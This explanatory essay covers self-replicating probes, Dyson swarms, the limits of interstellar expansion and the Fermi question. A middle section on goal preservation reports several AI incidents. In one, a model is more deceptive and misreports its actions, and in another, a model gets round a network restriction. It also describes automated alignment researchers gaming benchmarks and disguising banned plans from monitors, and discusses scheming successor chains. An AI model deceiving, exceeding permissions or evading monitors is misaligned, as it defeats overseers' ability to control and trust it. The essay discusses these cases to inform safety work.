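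The timetable depends heavily on which planet supplies the material. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) cites Dyson's estimate that dismantling and rearranging a planet the size of Jupiter would take as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. For Mercury, overcoming gravity would take only as much energy as the Sun emits in 79 minutes.

Thin collectors would matter even more at other stars. According to *Making Habitable Worlds* (2023), most known planetary systems have too little rocky material for megastructures, but a swarm made of foil could be built from a few large asteroids. The shortage of rock is uncertain because telescopes miss many small planets.

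### Where the six hours come from

Armstrong and Sandberg use "probe" to mean a replicator and the rocket that slows it on arrival. A launcher powered by the swarm provides the initial speed, so the probe carries fuel only for braking.

Even so, the fuel weighs far more than the replicator. If *v* is the speed to lose, *c* the speed of light and *u* the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust, then

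launch mass / replicator mass = exp[(*c*/*u*) × artanh(*v*/*c*)].

"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes that a fusion rocket's exhaust travels at 8.4 per cent of light speed. Stopping from 80 per cent of light speed then requires a launch mass about 450,000 times that of the replicator. A 30-gram replicator therefore needs a probe of 13.6 tonnes, which the paper rounds up to 15. A fission rocket could not practically stop from that speed because its exhaust is slower. An antimatter rocket could stop a probe of a few kilograms from 99 per cent of light speed.

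The table shows how long the swarm would take to collect enough energy to launch every probe. Launch masses are for the 30-gram replicator.

| Braking rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Time with a 30-gram replicator | Time with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
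| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The last row relies on the expansion of the universe to slow the probes, which works only for the most distant galaxies.

The six-hour figure comes from the fusion row. Accelerating a 15-tonne probe to 80 per cent of light speed takes 9×10²⁰ joules, so 1.52 billion probes need 1.37×10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits 3.8×10²⁶ watts. The swarm converts a third of that into usable power, and the launcher transfers half of that power to the probes, which leaves 6.3×10²⁵ watts. Dividing the energy by the power gives about 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

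Six hours is the time needed to collect the energy, and doesn't include building the launchers. Sending all the probes in that time would mean launching about 70,000 every second. To reach 80 per cent of light speed along a track as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, each would have to accelerate at about 40,000 times Earth's gravity. Armstrong and Sandberg mention electromagnetic guns, lasers and particle beams, and assume that one such system could be 50 per cent efficient. They do not expect anyone to devote a whole star to launching probes, and a civilisation could spread the same energy use over centuries.

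The weight of the replicator makes a much larger difference. The 500-tonne figure comes from Freitas's probe design, while the 30-gram figure is an estimate based on living things. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, yet each can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the data a replicator needs would fit into a few grams, and they allow some extra weight for mechanical arms. Replacing 30 grams with 500 tonnes multiplies every mass and energy by almost 17 million, so six hours becomes 11,400 years and each fusion probe weighs 250 million tonnes.

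But acorns, like algae, don't have to make solar collectors or rockets. The small replicator therefore depends on solving the closure problem at a much smaller scale than that of any existing design.

### Braking, dust and cosmic expansion

Armstrong and Sandberg consider the rockets and the dust between galaxies the most vulnerable parts of their plan. The calculation for each has a poorly known quantity in an exponent.

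The 2013 calculation assumes that fuel makes up 95 per cent of the rocket's mass and that the rocket can gradually consume the rest of its structure as propellant. If the fusion exhaust were a fifth slower than assumed, the probe would be about 26 times heavier, and the six-hour estimate would rise to more than six days. Sandberg's later paper *Space races* (2018) uses a faster fusion exhaust, at 11.9 per cent of light speed, which would cut the 15-tonne probe to about 300 kilograms. A probe might also save fuel by braking with a magnetic sail against the target galaxy's magnetic field, but the 2013 calculation leaves this out.

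Dust is most dangerous at the highest speed. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with 800,000 joules, roughly the energy of a grenade and the most that Armstrong and Sandberg think a probe could survive. To expect one arrival, a civilisation must launch

*e*^(*dA*ρ) probes,

where *d* is the distance, *A* is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the number of dangerous grains in a given volume. For the farthest galaxies this comes to about 31, which they round up to 40. With ten times as much dust, the same formula gives about 700 trillion.

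They also assume that each probe can fold up to a cross-section of one square centimetre while it coasts. That may be possible for the 5-kilogram antimatter probe, but at that cross-section a 15-tonne fusion probe with the density of water would have to be 150 kilometres long. A wider probe could carry a shield, but the shield's mass would require more fuel for braking.

Gas is another problem inside galaxies, where space is less empty. Sandberg calculates that at 87 per cent of light speed, ordinary interstellar gas would deliver 46,000 watts per square metre to the front of a probe, about five times the intensity of sunlight at Mercury. Launching at such speeds directly from the Sun might not be feasible. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that probes could first travel to staging points outside the Milky Way, which would add little time on a cosmic scale.

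The expansion of the universe limits how far probes can go, because distant galaxies are receding faster and faster. A probe launched once at 50 per cent of light speed can reach galaxies that are now about 4 billion light years away. At 99 per cent the limit is about 13 billion, and light sent today can reach only about 15 billion. Sandberg reports that stopping every billion years to build up speed again would extend the range of the slower probes by 86 per cent. Expansion has almost no effect within a cluster of galaxies, so it doesn't limit the settlement of the Milky Way.

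### Reaching every star in one galaxy

Earlier proposals usually had probes travel from one star to the next. Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending them straight to their final targets, because a longer trip through empty space takes more time but hardly any more fuel. A replicator that lands in another galaxy would build its own swarm and launch probes to all the stars in that galaxy almost at once. Two or three generations of replicators could then reach nearly every star, with most of the total time spent travelling.

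The popular version requires machines to spread through only the Milky Way, which makes the engineering much easier. In a rough calculation with the same formulas, the Sun's swarm sends one 500-tonne replicator with a fission rocket to each of the galaxy's 250 billion stars. If the probes travel at 50 per cent of light speed, the swarm needs about a million years to collect the energy to launch them. At 10 per cent it needs about four months, because the probes need much less fuel to stop. A dust grain also hits a probe with about 1,200 times less energy at 10 per cent of light speed than at 99 per cent.

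Heavy replicators are therefore a serious obstacle to fast travel between galaxies, but a much smaller one to slow spread through a single galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg cite a 1981 estimate by William Newman and Carl Sagan that slower ships would take between 50 million and a billion years to settle the galactic disc, compared with about a million years for probes travelling at a tenth of light speed. Both times are long compared with human history, but shorter than the galaxy's age of about 10 billion years.

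### Why the doublings have to stop

A swarm around one star can grow exponentially until it runs out of sunlight or material. A simple calculation, not from Armstrong and Sandberg, shows what would happen if the same growth continued across the galaxy. It treats every star as a copy of the Sun.

| Energy use | Watts | Doublings from today | Date at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity today | 2×10¹³ | 0 | Now |
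| The whole output of the Sun | 3.8×10²⁶ | 44 | Year 44 |
| 250 billion Suns | About 10³⁸ | 82 | Year 82 |

The last row is impossible, because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Growth would fall behind the table as early as year 45, when it requires a second star, because the nearest one is more than four light years away. Machines that left in year 44 and travelled at the speed of light could be no more than 38 light years away by year 82. At the stellar density Sandberg uses, the space within that distance contains about 900 stars.

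Most stars are fainter than the Sun, but even if the average star had only a tenth of the Sun's output, there would be only about three fewer doublings. The speed of light would limit expansion even if growth were slow. At 2 per cent a year, 82 doublings take about 2,900 years, far less than light needs to cross the galaxy.

The resources that machines can reach between the stars grow at most with the cube of time, as with Arbib's expanding sphere of probes. At that pace, the growth rate after *t* years is 3/*t*, which is 3 per cent a year after a century and 0.03 per cent after 10,000 years. Because the galaxy is a thin disc, growth slows further once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick.

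More intelligence or energy can't remove this limit. Sandberg considers an ideal case in which machines can turn matter entirely into energy. If a fraction *f* of the available mass becomes probes and the rest powers them, their speed is

*v* = *c* × √(1 − *f*²).

With *f* at 60 per cent, the probes travel at 80 per cent of light speed. Doubling the available mass while launching the same probes raises their speed to 95 per cent, and doubling it again raises it to 99 per cent. After that, further resources add almost no speed.

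Growth near home still helps a little. Sandberg compares two groups racing to a place 200 light years away. The first has 80 per cent of the solar system's resources, sets off at 83 per cent of light speed and arrives after 240 years. The second can reach only 55 per cent of light speed and would need 361 years. If it first gathers energy from nearby stars, it can arrive after 214 years and win, but no amount of energy would get it there in less than 200.

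An explosion in software or industry could therefore be over long before expansion into the galaxy had properly begun. This favours the three-stage view for anything beyond the solar system. Even if the single-explosion view were right about the solar system itself, expansion between the stars would still be a separate and much slower process.

### What physics permits and what anyone can build

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, meaning that they look for machines that are compatible with known physics and might plausibly be built one day. They make two broad assumptions, that anything that happens in nature can eventually happen under human control and that any task people can perform can be automated. The first assumption supports the small replicator, since living cells copy themselves. The second supports the Mercury project, since people could in principle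 run a small mine there today.

They expect self-replicators and suitable AI at some point "over the next few millennia", and the 31 years begin only once these exist. Their work gives good reason to think that energy and matter would not prevent machines from settling the galaxy. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could build a working replicator, a launcher for relativistic speeds or electronics that survive a voyage of a million years, none of which has been built.

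Believers in a single explosion expect superhuman AI to develop advanced spacecraft very quickly. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who thinks that a fast-improving population of AI systems would probably develop spacecraft travelling near the speed of light within a year or two. Epoch AI finds very rapid progress in AI itself quite plausible, but objects that almost nobody has estimated how hard it would be to develop such a spacecraft or a Dyson swarm. It proposes choosing one technology, specifying how many AI workers there are and how fast they think, and estimating how long they would need to develop it. The only public example it could name was Binder's work on energy.

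Calculations of this kind have sometimes been right. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space, and a liquid-fuelled rocket first got there 41 years later. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples. Tsiolkovsky's calculation also barely covered pumps, steering or cooling, and engineers had to solve those problems by building rockets and watching them fail.

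AI could shorten much of that work with simulations and tests inside the solar system, but a full test of an interstellar probe would still take years. At 80 per cent of light speed, the probe would take more than five years to reach the nearest star, and its first report would take another four to come back. If the replicator failed on arrival, its designers would learn about it nearly ten years after launch.

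## Whether successors keep their makers' goals

A probe could survive its voyage and copy itself without error, yet do something its builders did not want. The question of goal preservation is whether a successor pursues the aims of the system or people that built it. Good's docility condition would have to hold through a long series of designs and billions of copies. People have to control the machines that start the process, each machine has to pass its aims on to the next, and someone has to keep distant colonies to a common plan. At every stage, much depends on whether a fault is found before the next generation starts work.

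### People and the first machines

Suppose testers need three months to find a subtle fault in a new AI system. If each system takes a year to build its successor, they can repair the fault before the successor is finished, but if each takes a month, three more generations will already have descended from the faulty system.

Ord thinks recursive self-improvement could be extremely dangerous for similar reasons. It would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research, a company's own deliberations or society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between releases would also remove the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. And a single unaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with those of its builders, could deliberately corrupt every later one. If it prepares its successor's training data and safety tests, it may need to succeed only once, because the successor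 can do the same for the next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that people may have little or no oversight of AI research once machines do it.

A more capable model can be harder to control than the one before it. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (Digital Trends) reports that it was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, but that it sometimes continued without permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe.

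These changes may be connected, because training that rewards a model for getting past obstacles could also teach it to get past limits. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. OpenAI had not established the cause but planned to investigate it.

One version earlier, the trend had apparently gone the other way. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but Mint notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Behaviour therefore doesn't reliably improve from one version to the next, and different tests can give different impressions of the same model.

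The case is limited evidence about self-improvement. The press reports give no failure rates, and this was not a machine failing to pass its aims to a successor, because people still directed the model's development. Control also worked, since testers found the problem and the company had time to act.

In another incident that month, a different OpenAI model got round a network restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Such a delay matters less when each generation of a system takes months, but a system that can rewrite its own scaffold in seconds could go through many versions before anyone intervened.

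AI could also speed up the search for faults and repairs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this work to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Five instances worked in parallel on one fault at a time in a small open model. The ten faults included deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past safety training. Each instance proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. A monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger AI.

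The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. For deception they closed 85 per cent, while methods proposed by six experienced human researchers closed 20 per cent on average. But the humans had at most eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI's best result came from roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

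Another experiment is closer to a chain of successors. Claude Sonnet 5 had to prepare training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a system two points above it on the Epoch Capabilities Index. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had closed 65 per cent of the gap on a simulated audit, while the released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72 per cent. So a weaker system can help to align a slightly stronger one. The result somewhat overstates Sonnet's success, because its search optimised for the same audit and the early version had already received some alignment training.

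The AI researchers sometimes cheated. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 proposed methods:

- 26 resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score;
- 10 built training data that imitated the tests;
- 8 tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer.

Some did more than one of these, and none became a method that Chen and colleagues reported. The low count is only moderately reassuring, because the monitors relied partly on the systems' written reasoning, and Chen and colleagues say their AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

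A larger limit is that every fault in the study already had a benchmark. New or very rare faults have none, so an automated researcher has no score to improve. Other faults may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment could keep improving but fall behind capability, where feedback is easier to get.

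### Each machine and its successor

Several proposals for aligning very powerful AI rely on a chain of this kind. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which Agent 0 helps people judge whether Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 helps them judge Agent 2, and so on. At each step, they try to determine whether the next agent is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The plan needs Agent 0 not to be scheming, and it works best if each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, because researchers could then hope that Agent 0 can do the extra work needed to align Agent 1.

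Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute are more concerned with honest mistakes than with sabotage by a scheming agent, though sabotage would also break the chain. A company can test within hours whether a new model is better at mathematics, but it can't safely give a powerful model freedom just to see whether the model would abuse it. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect tests and judge what the results mean. Training an AI to produce research that people approve of removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they miss. In other fields, later work often exposes such errors, but here a company may have deployed the dangerous system by then.

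Combining many tests also requires judgement. Suppose ten tests each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a scheming system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 10 million. If all ten share one blind spot, the chance is one in five. AI researchers with the same training are likely to share blind spots, so a safety assessment could be badly wrong even if each result in it is accurate.

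A designer could skip testing its successor if it could predict exactly what the successor would do, but this is impossible when the successor is much smarter. Anyone who could predict every move of a stronger chess program could play those moves and be just as strong. People can still predict that the program will win, because they know its goal. The designer likewise has to rely on general facts about its successor's aims and methods, without knowing its individual decisions. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, two researchers at MIRI, called this "Vingean reflection" in a 2015 paper, after Vernor Vinge.

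*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, examines whether a designer could prove such general facts. "Tiling" refers to the hope that a design could repeat through the generations like tiles on a floor.

Suppose an AI runs a dam and opens a gate only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that doing so won't flood the town downstream. It wants to build a faster successor with the same rule and the same axioms. The first AI can't check each of the successor's decisions in advance, because the successor will face storms that the first AI can't foresee. Instead, it has to prove that the town is safe whenever the successor opens a gate. It knows that the successor will always have a proof of this, but to conclude that the town is safe, it must also show that whatever its own axioms prove is true.

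Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, blocks that step. For any statement *P*, axioms that prove "if *P* is provable from these axioms, then *P* is true" also prove *P* itself. If the axioms could prove that everything provable from them is true, they would therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

The designer can prove that a weaker set of axioms is reliable and build a successor that uses that set. The successor then needs a still weaker set for its own successor. If the first designer starts with 100 extra axioms, each allowing a proof that the set below it is reliable, the chain can run for about 100 generations before the extra axioms run out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial solutions, but these had drawbacks, and Fallenstein and Soares still regarded the problem as unsolved two years later.

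This is an obstacle to certainty, but it would not stop anyone from building successors. AI companies train new models without proving anything about their aims, just as engineers build aircraft without proving that they will never crash. But without a proof, every generation carries some risk of losing the goal, and the risk adds up over a long chain. The table shows the chance that a goal survives, assuming that each generation independently has the same chance of passing it on intact and that no one restores it once it is lost.

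| Chance of passing the goal on | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If each generation has a 99 per cent chance of passing on its goal, the chance that the goal survives 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they probably would not be. If the 1 per cent risk came entirely from one flaw in a method that every generation used, the goal would survive in 99 per cent of chains, however long they ran. A shared flaw would therefore make a long chain safer than the table suggests, although it would also make ten tests of one system less reassuring.

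The table also shows a drawback of small steps. A hundredfold gain takes 49 generations if each gains 10 per cent, but only seven if each doubles capability. If the goal has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each generation, it has a 61 per cent chance of surviving 49 generations and a 93 per cent chance of surviving seven. For the small steps to be as safe overall, each must carry only about a seventh of the risk of a large one. That is plausible if a small change is much easier to check, which is an assumption behind the plan with successive agents, but no one has measured it.

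An AI could decide that building a better AI is too risky, because the new system might not share its goals. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that this is much the same problem people face when they build AI, and that it makes the incentives for self-improvement more complicated than usually thought. He is disputing the usual argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to improve itself, since a more capable system is more likely to achieve it.

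An AI would not avoid the problem by editing its own code. As Salib points out, if the changed system ended up with different goals, it would want to keep them. An AI might be able to predict such a change and stop just before it happened, but Salib doubts it could do so unless it had solved interpretability, the problem of determining what a system is doing, and why, from its internal workings.

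His argument depends on the order in which abilities appear. On the Lawfare podcast, he said that recursive self-improvement would be less dangerous than the standard story suggests if AI systems could understand the risk before they could improve themselves. A system that gained the abilities in the opposite order might build its successor before it understood the risk.

Competition could also make the gamble worthwhile. Suppose an AI has a 90 per cent chance of achieving its goal as it is. A successor would have a 99 per cent chance of achieving that goal if it shared it, and no chance if it didn't. Building the successor makes sense only if it is at least 91 per cent likely to share the goal. If a rival is likely to overtake the AI, reducing the AI's own chance to 30 per cent, the successor need only be just over 30 per cent likely to share the goal. The AI's reluctance may not matter,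 because companies choose which systems do their research and can replace one that refuses.

The other main reply is that some improvements are easy to trust. Running the same program on faster chips does not change its aims, and an AI might be able to check a small change to an algorithm thoroughly. An AI with a very simple goal might also find it easier to confirm that a successor shared it. These replies are convincing for the early steps, but weaker for the large redesigns that a long explosion would probably need once the easy improvements had run out.

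*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, takes the more common view that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, though not necessarily in ways that people would like. Even if every machine preserved its goals perfectly in its successor, a first system with the wrong aims would pass them on to all the machines that followed.

### A centre and its colonies

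Distance makes supervision slower still. In *Where are the aliens?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a podcast interview, Anders Sandberg observes that a signal can now travel between any two people alive in about a seventh of a second or less. If a colony 1,000 light years away changed its aims today, the news would take 1,000 years to reach Earth, and new instructions would take another 1,000 to reach the colony. Ships sent in response at 80 per cent of light speed would arrive 2,250 years after the change. If the colony built one new generation of machines a year, the instructions would reach machines 2,000 generations after those that changed their aims.

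A threat of force would not help much either. Sandberg estimates that a fast-moving civilisation might need only 100 to 200 years after its first radio signals to spread far enough into space to be very hard to wipe out. The centre could not respond to a rebellion until light from it arrived, so even a force travelling at nearly the speed of light could get there within 100 years only if the rebellion was less than 50 light years away. Beyond the nearest stars, any enforcement would have to be local. Sandberg suggests that advanced civilisations would have police machines spread widely through space that could repair and copy themselves. The centre would then have to rely on those machines to keep the goals it gave them.

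Control is impossible even in principle over the largest distances, because the expansion of the universe would prevent a probe sent to the farthest reachable galaxies from ever returning or reporting back. According to Sandberg, a probe could travel at most about 2.5 billion parsecs, or 8 billion light years, and still send a message home. Colonists beyond that distance would have to bring any rules the centre wanted them to follow and keep interpreting those rules in the same way.

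Keeping the written instructions intact is the easier part. Arbib asked what would happen if probes mutated, but Sandberg thinks people underestimate how reliable the copying could be. He says a well-designed probe would use error-correcting codes, which store extra information so that a machine can detect and repair mistakes, and that its programming would almost certainly never change in the history of the universe.

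The simplest such code keeps several copies of each bit and takes a majority vote. Suppose a probe's program contains a trillion bits, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong when the probe checks it. With a single copy, about a million bits would be wrong. With nine copies, the vote gives the wrong bit only if at least five of the copies are wrong, which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁸. If 250 billion probes, one for each star in the galaxy, made this check once, the chance of even one wrong bit among them would be about one in 30,000. More copies would make that chance small enough to allow for repeated checks over a long voyage.

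This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the checking machinery works. Error correction also protects only the program's text, so it would preserve any mistake the designers made in every copy. A probe that learns, or that designs better probes, changes its program on purpose, and a majority vote doesn't show whether the new version serves the old aims. Error correction therefore suits simple replicators much better than the self-improving machines of the popular version.

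Colonies could also diverge if the probes that founded them were identical. Sandberg points out that cultures replicate too, when one settlement founds another. A culture unusually keen to expand would found more settlements, and many of them would be just as keen. He describes the possible result as a locust storm that lives only to settle more worlds, which might be a poor use of the universe's resources.

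The idea comes from Robin Hanson's 1998 paper "Burning the Cosmic Commons". Hanson argued that because nothing travels faster than light, selection could eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave, whatever their founders intended. It would affect which places they settle, how long they stay, how many ships they launch and how fast those ships fly.

The frontier can end up with different values from the centre even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose all colonists travel in hops of 10 light years at a tenth of light speed, so each trip takes 100 years. Most groups stay 1,000 years at each star before sending out new ships, but a few stay only 100. The patient groups advance 10 light years every 1,100 years and the hasty ones every 200. After 20,000 years, the hasty groups have reached 1,000 light years from home and the patient ones about 180. Every settlement beyond about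 180 light years descends from the hasty groups, even if they were only 1 per cent of the original colonists.

This kind of selection requires differences between colonies that their descendants inherit. It couldn't happen if every colony kept exactly the same rules, but a single fast-spreading lineage could be enough to start it. Leaving sooner also gives only a limited advantage. If patient groups stayed 100 years at each star and hasty ones 10, the hasty ones would advance less than twice as fast, because both would spend most of their time travelling. The hasty groups might also lose stars they reached first to slower colonists who arrive later with more resources.

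Sandberg proposes cutting the number of generations. Crossing the galaxy 10 light years at a time would take about 10,000 hops. Even if each hop had a 99.99 per cent chance of preserving the original goal, the goal would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving the whole journey. Under the plan he developed with Armstrong, machines could reach nearly every star in two or three generations, leaving little opportunity for copying errors or selection.

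Direct launches would help only during the expansion. After landing, a colony that kept redesigning its machines could still drift from the original plan, and the centre would be hundreds or thousands of years away, too far to intervene. A centre that cared most about preserving its goals would have reason to send machines that could build and repair but not improve themselves. But these machines would gradually fall behind those of any colony that allowed its machines to change.

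## Whether machines would want to spread, and what the empty sky shows

A machine that could keep its goals intact across the galaxy would still need a reason to spread. Moravec's companies leave Earth to avoid taxes, and Tipler's probes go because a civilisation sends them, but a forecast about machines in general must identify a motive that most of them would share. If there is one, and if other civilisations have built such machines, we might expect to see signs of them in the sky.

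### Why almost any goal could lead outwards

The usual answer, which Yudkowsky gave, is that matter and energy help with almost any goal. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called such tendencies drives because they would appear unless someone explicitly counteracted them.

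Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divided the argument into two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine would not necessarily abandon a trivial goal as it became more intelligent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals. A machine that calculates digits of pi and a machine that composes operas could both get more done with the energy of a second star, even if neither had a final goal involving space.

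The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested the convergence thesis by asking what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He found that it would lean towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and having more choices later, but would have no general bias towards acquiring resources. A random desire is as likely to favour leaving a star alone as using it. The goals people give machines are less evenly balanced, since most involve making, discovering or protecting something. Gallow's result is therefore a good reason not to treat expansion as a law of rational behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about the machines people are likely to build.

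### Reasons to stay at home

Some goals would give a machine little reason to spread. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible. But even a machine that only had to supply one town with water might expand into space. If it were 99.99 per cent sure of succeeding, it could still use more resources to reduce the remaining risk, perhaps by building spare reservoirs and then a defence against asteroids. To prevent this, its designers would have to set a level of certainty at which it would stop.

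A machine might also stay at home to avoid creating rivals. A colony with a whole star's energy could threaten the machine that founded it, especially if the colony's aims drifted. However, staying at home would leave the same stars for other civilisations to take. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that even a civilisation with no use for the universe might occupy it first, because others could use those resources against it and keeping a few idle police probes in place would take little effort. Which risk seems greater depends on whether the machine trusts its own copies more than unknown civilisations. It probably would if the copies couldn't redesign themselves.

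An agreement not to spread works only if everyone able to launch a probe keeps to it. Suppose a civilisation contains 500 such groups, and each is 99 per cent likely to hold back. If they decide independently, the chance that all hold back is only 0.7 per cent. Armstrong and Sandberg list several groups that might want to go, including space enthusiasts, some religious movements, people who want to fill the universe with happy lives, and criminals or oppressed minorities trying to escape. As a civilisation's energy supply grows, smaller and smaller groups could have enough energy to leave.

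A government could try to stop others from expanding into space, but the surest way would be to reach their destinations first. In Oxford University's *Silence in the sky*, Armstrong calls such pre-emption perhaps the best reason for expansion. A civilisation determined to prevent expansion might therefore have to expand itself, although its probes could remain inconspicuous.

### Waiting for a colder universe

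In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggest that advanced civilisations may be asleep. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers. The minimum energy needed to erase information, known as Landauer's limit, is proportional to temperature. Space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years, it will have cooled to its final temperature, roughly 10³⁰ times lower. A civilisation that saved its energy until then could apparently do 10³⁰ times as much computing.

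Even computing methods that avoid erasing information would have to correct errors, which uses energy. The wait might not feel long, because a civilisation of machine minds could pause itself and experience a trillion years as an instant.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that a computer doesn't have to send its waste heat into the background of space. It can use any two objects at different temperatures to power error correction until their temperatures are equal. The number of errors it can correct this way depends on the objects and not on the temperature of space, so waiting for space to cool helps a civilisation only after it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such temperature difference.

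If that is right, the physics gives civilisations a reason to expand early. The original hypothesis also has them expand early, because it assumes that they claim their territory before going to sleep. It could explain a quiet universe only if the sleepers also left guards to stop anyone else from using their resources. They would have reason to prevent waste too, and some of them would want to stop galaxies from drifting out of reach. Doing so would mean moving galaxies, which would be highly visible, and astronomers have seen no sign of it.

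### Why nobody seems to have arrived

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where all the aliens were. The Fermi question is why we see no sign of other civilisations if expansion through space is feasible.

In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that ours was probably the first civilisation in the galaxy. No visitors from other stars live on Earth, yet even ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would have had ample time to spread through the galaxy. Hart thought that a lack of interest in travel, or self-destruction, could explain their absence only if it applied to every other civilisation throughout the galaxy's history. Tipler strengthened the argument with self-replicating probes, since a civilisation would need to launch only a few. He estimated that they could cover the galaxy in less than 300 million years, even with slow rockets.

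Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that Tipler's probes would be too dangerous to build. If the probes copied themselves without limit, they would eventually consume the galaxy, so any prudent civilisation would refuse to make them and try to stop others from doing so. Sagan and Newman also expected settlement by living beings to be much slower than Hart did, because a stable population has little need for new worlds.

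The danger they describe is real, but builders could try to limit each probe to a few copies. Their argument also needs every civilisation to be prudent, or the prudent ones to police the rest, which would require a presence across the galaxy. Their warning that a failure to find evidence isn't proof of absence is more convincing. People have searched very little of the solar system, and a small inactive probe on an asteroid would be easy to miss.

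Armstrong and Sandberg extended the problem beyond the Milky Way. The table shows how many galaxies are close enough that probes launched from them could have reached us by now.

| Launch date | At 50% of light speed | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years ago | 263,000 | 1.03 million | 1.89 million |
| 2 billion years ago | 2.57 million | 9.63 million | 16.7 million |
| 5 billion years ago | 76.9 million | 245 million | 388 million |

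Launches that long ago are plausible because many Earth-like planets are billions of years older than ours. Suppose each of the 2.57 million galaxies in the middle row had produced one civilisation capable of the journey. If each civilisation had about one chance in 3.7 million of expanding towards us, there would be an even chance that none came. These figures assume that probes can survive intergalactic dust and brake on arrival, but Hart's argument needs only slow travel within one galaxy.

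### Civilisations may be extremely rare

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that an empty sky should not be surprising. They examine the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the share of suitable planets on which life begins and how long a civilisation remains detectable. People usually enter a single best guess for each factor, which hides how uncertain the guesses are.

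Suppose, as a simplified example, that the chance of a civilisation arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each gives one chance in a billion per star, or 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy would then be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if a computer simulates many galaxies, drawing each factor at random from its range, 21 per cent of them are empty. The average is still 100, because a minority of very crowded galaxies makes up for the empty ones.

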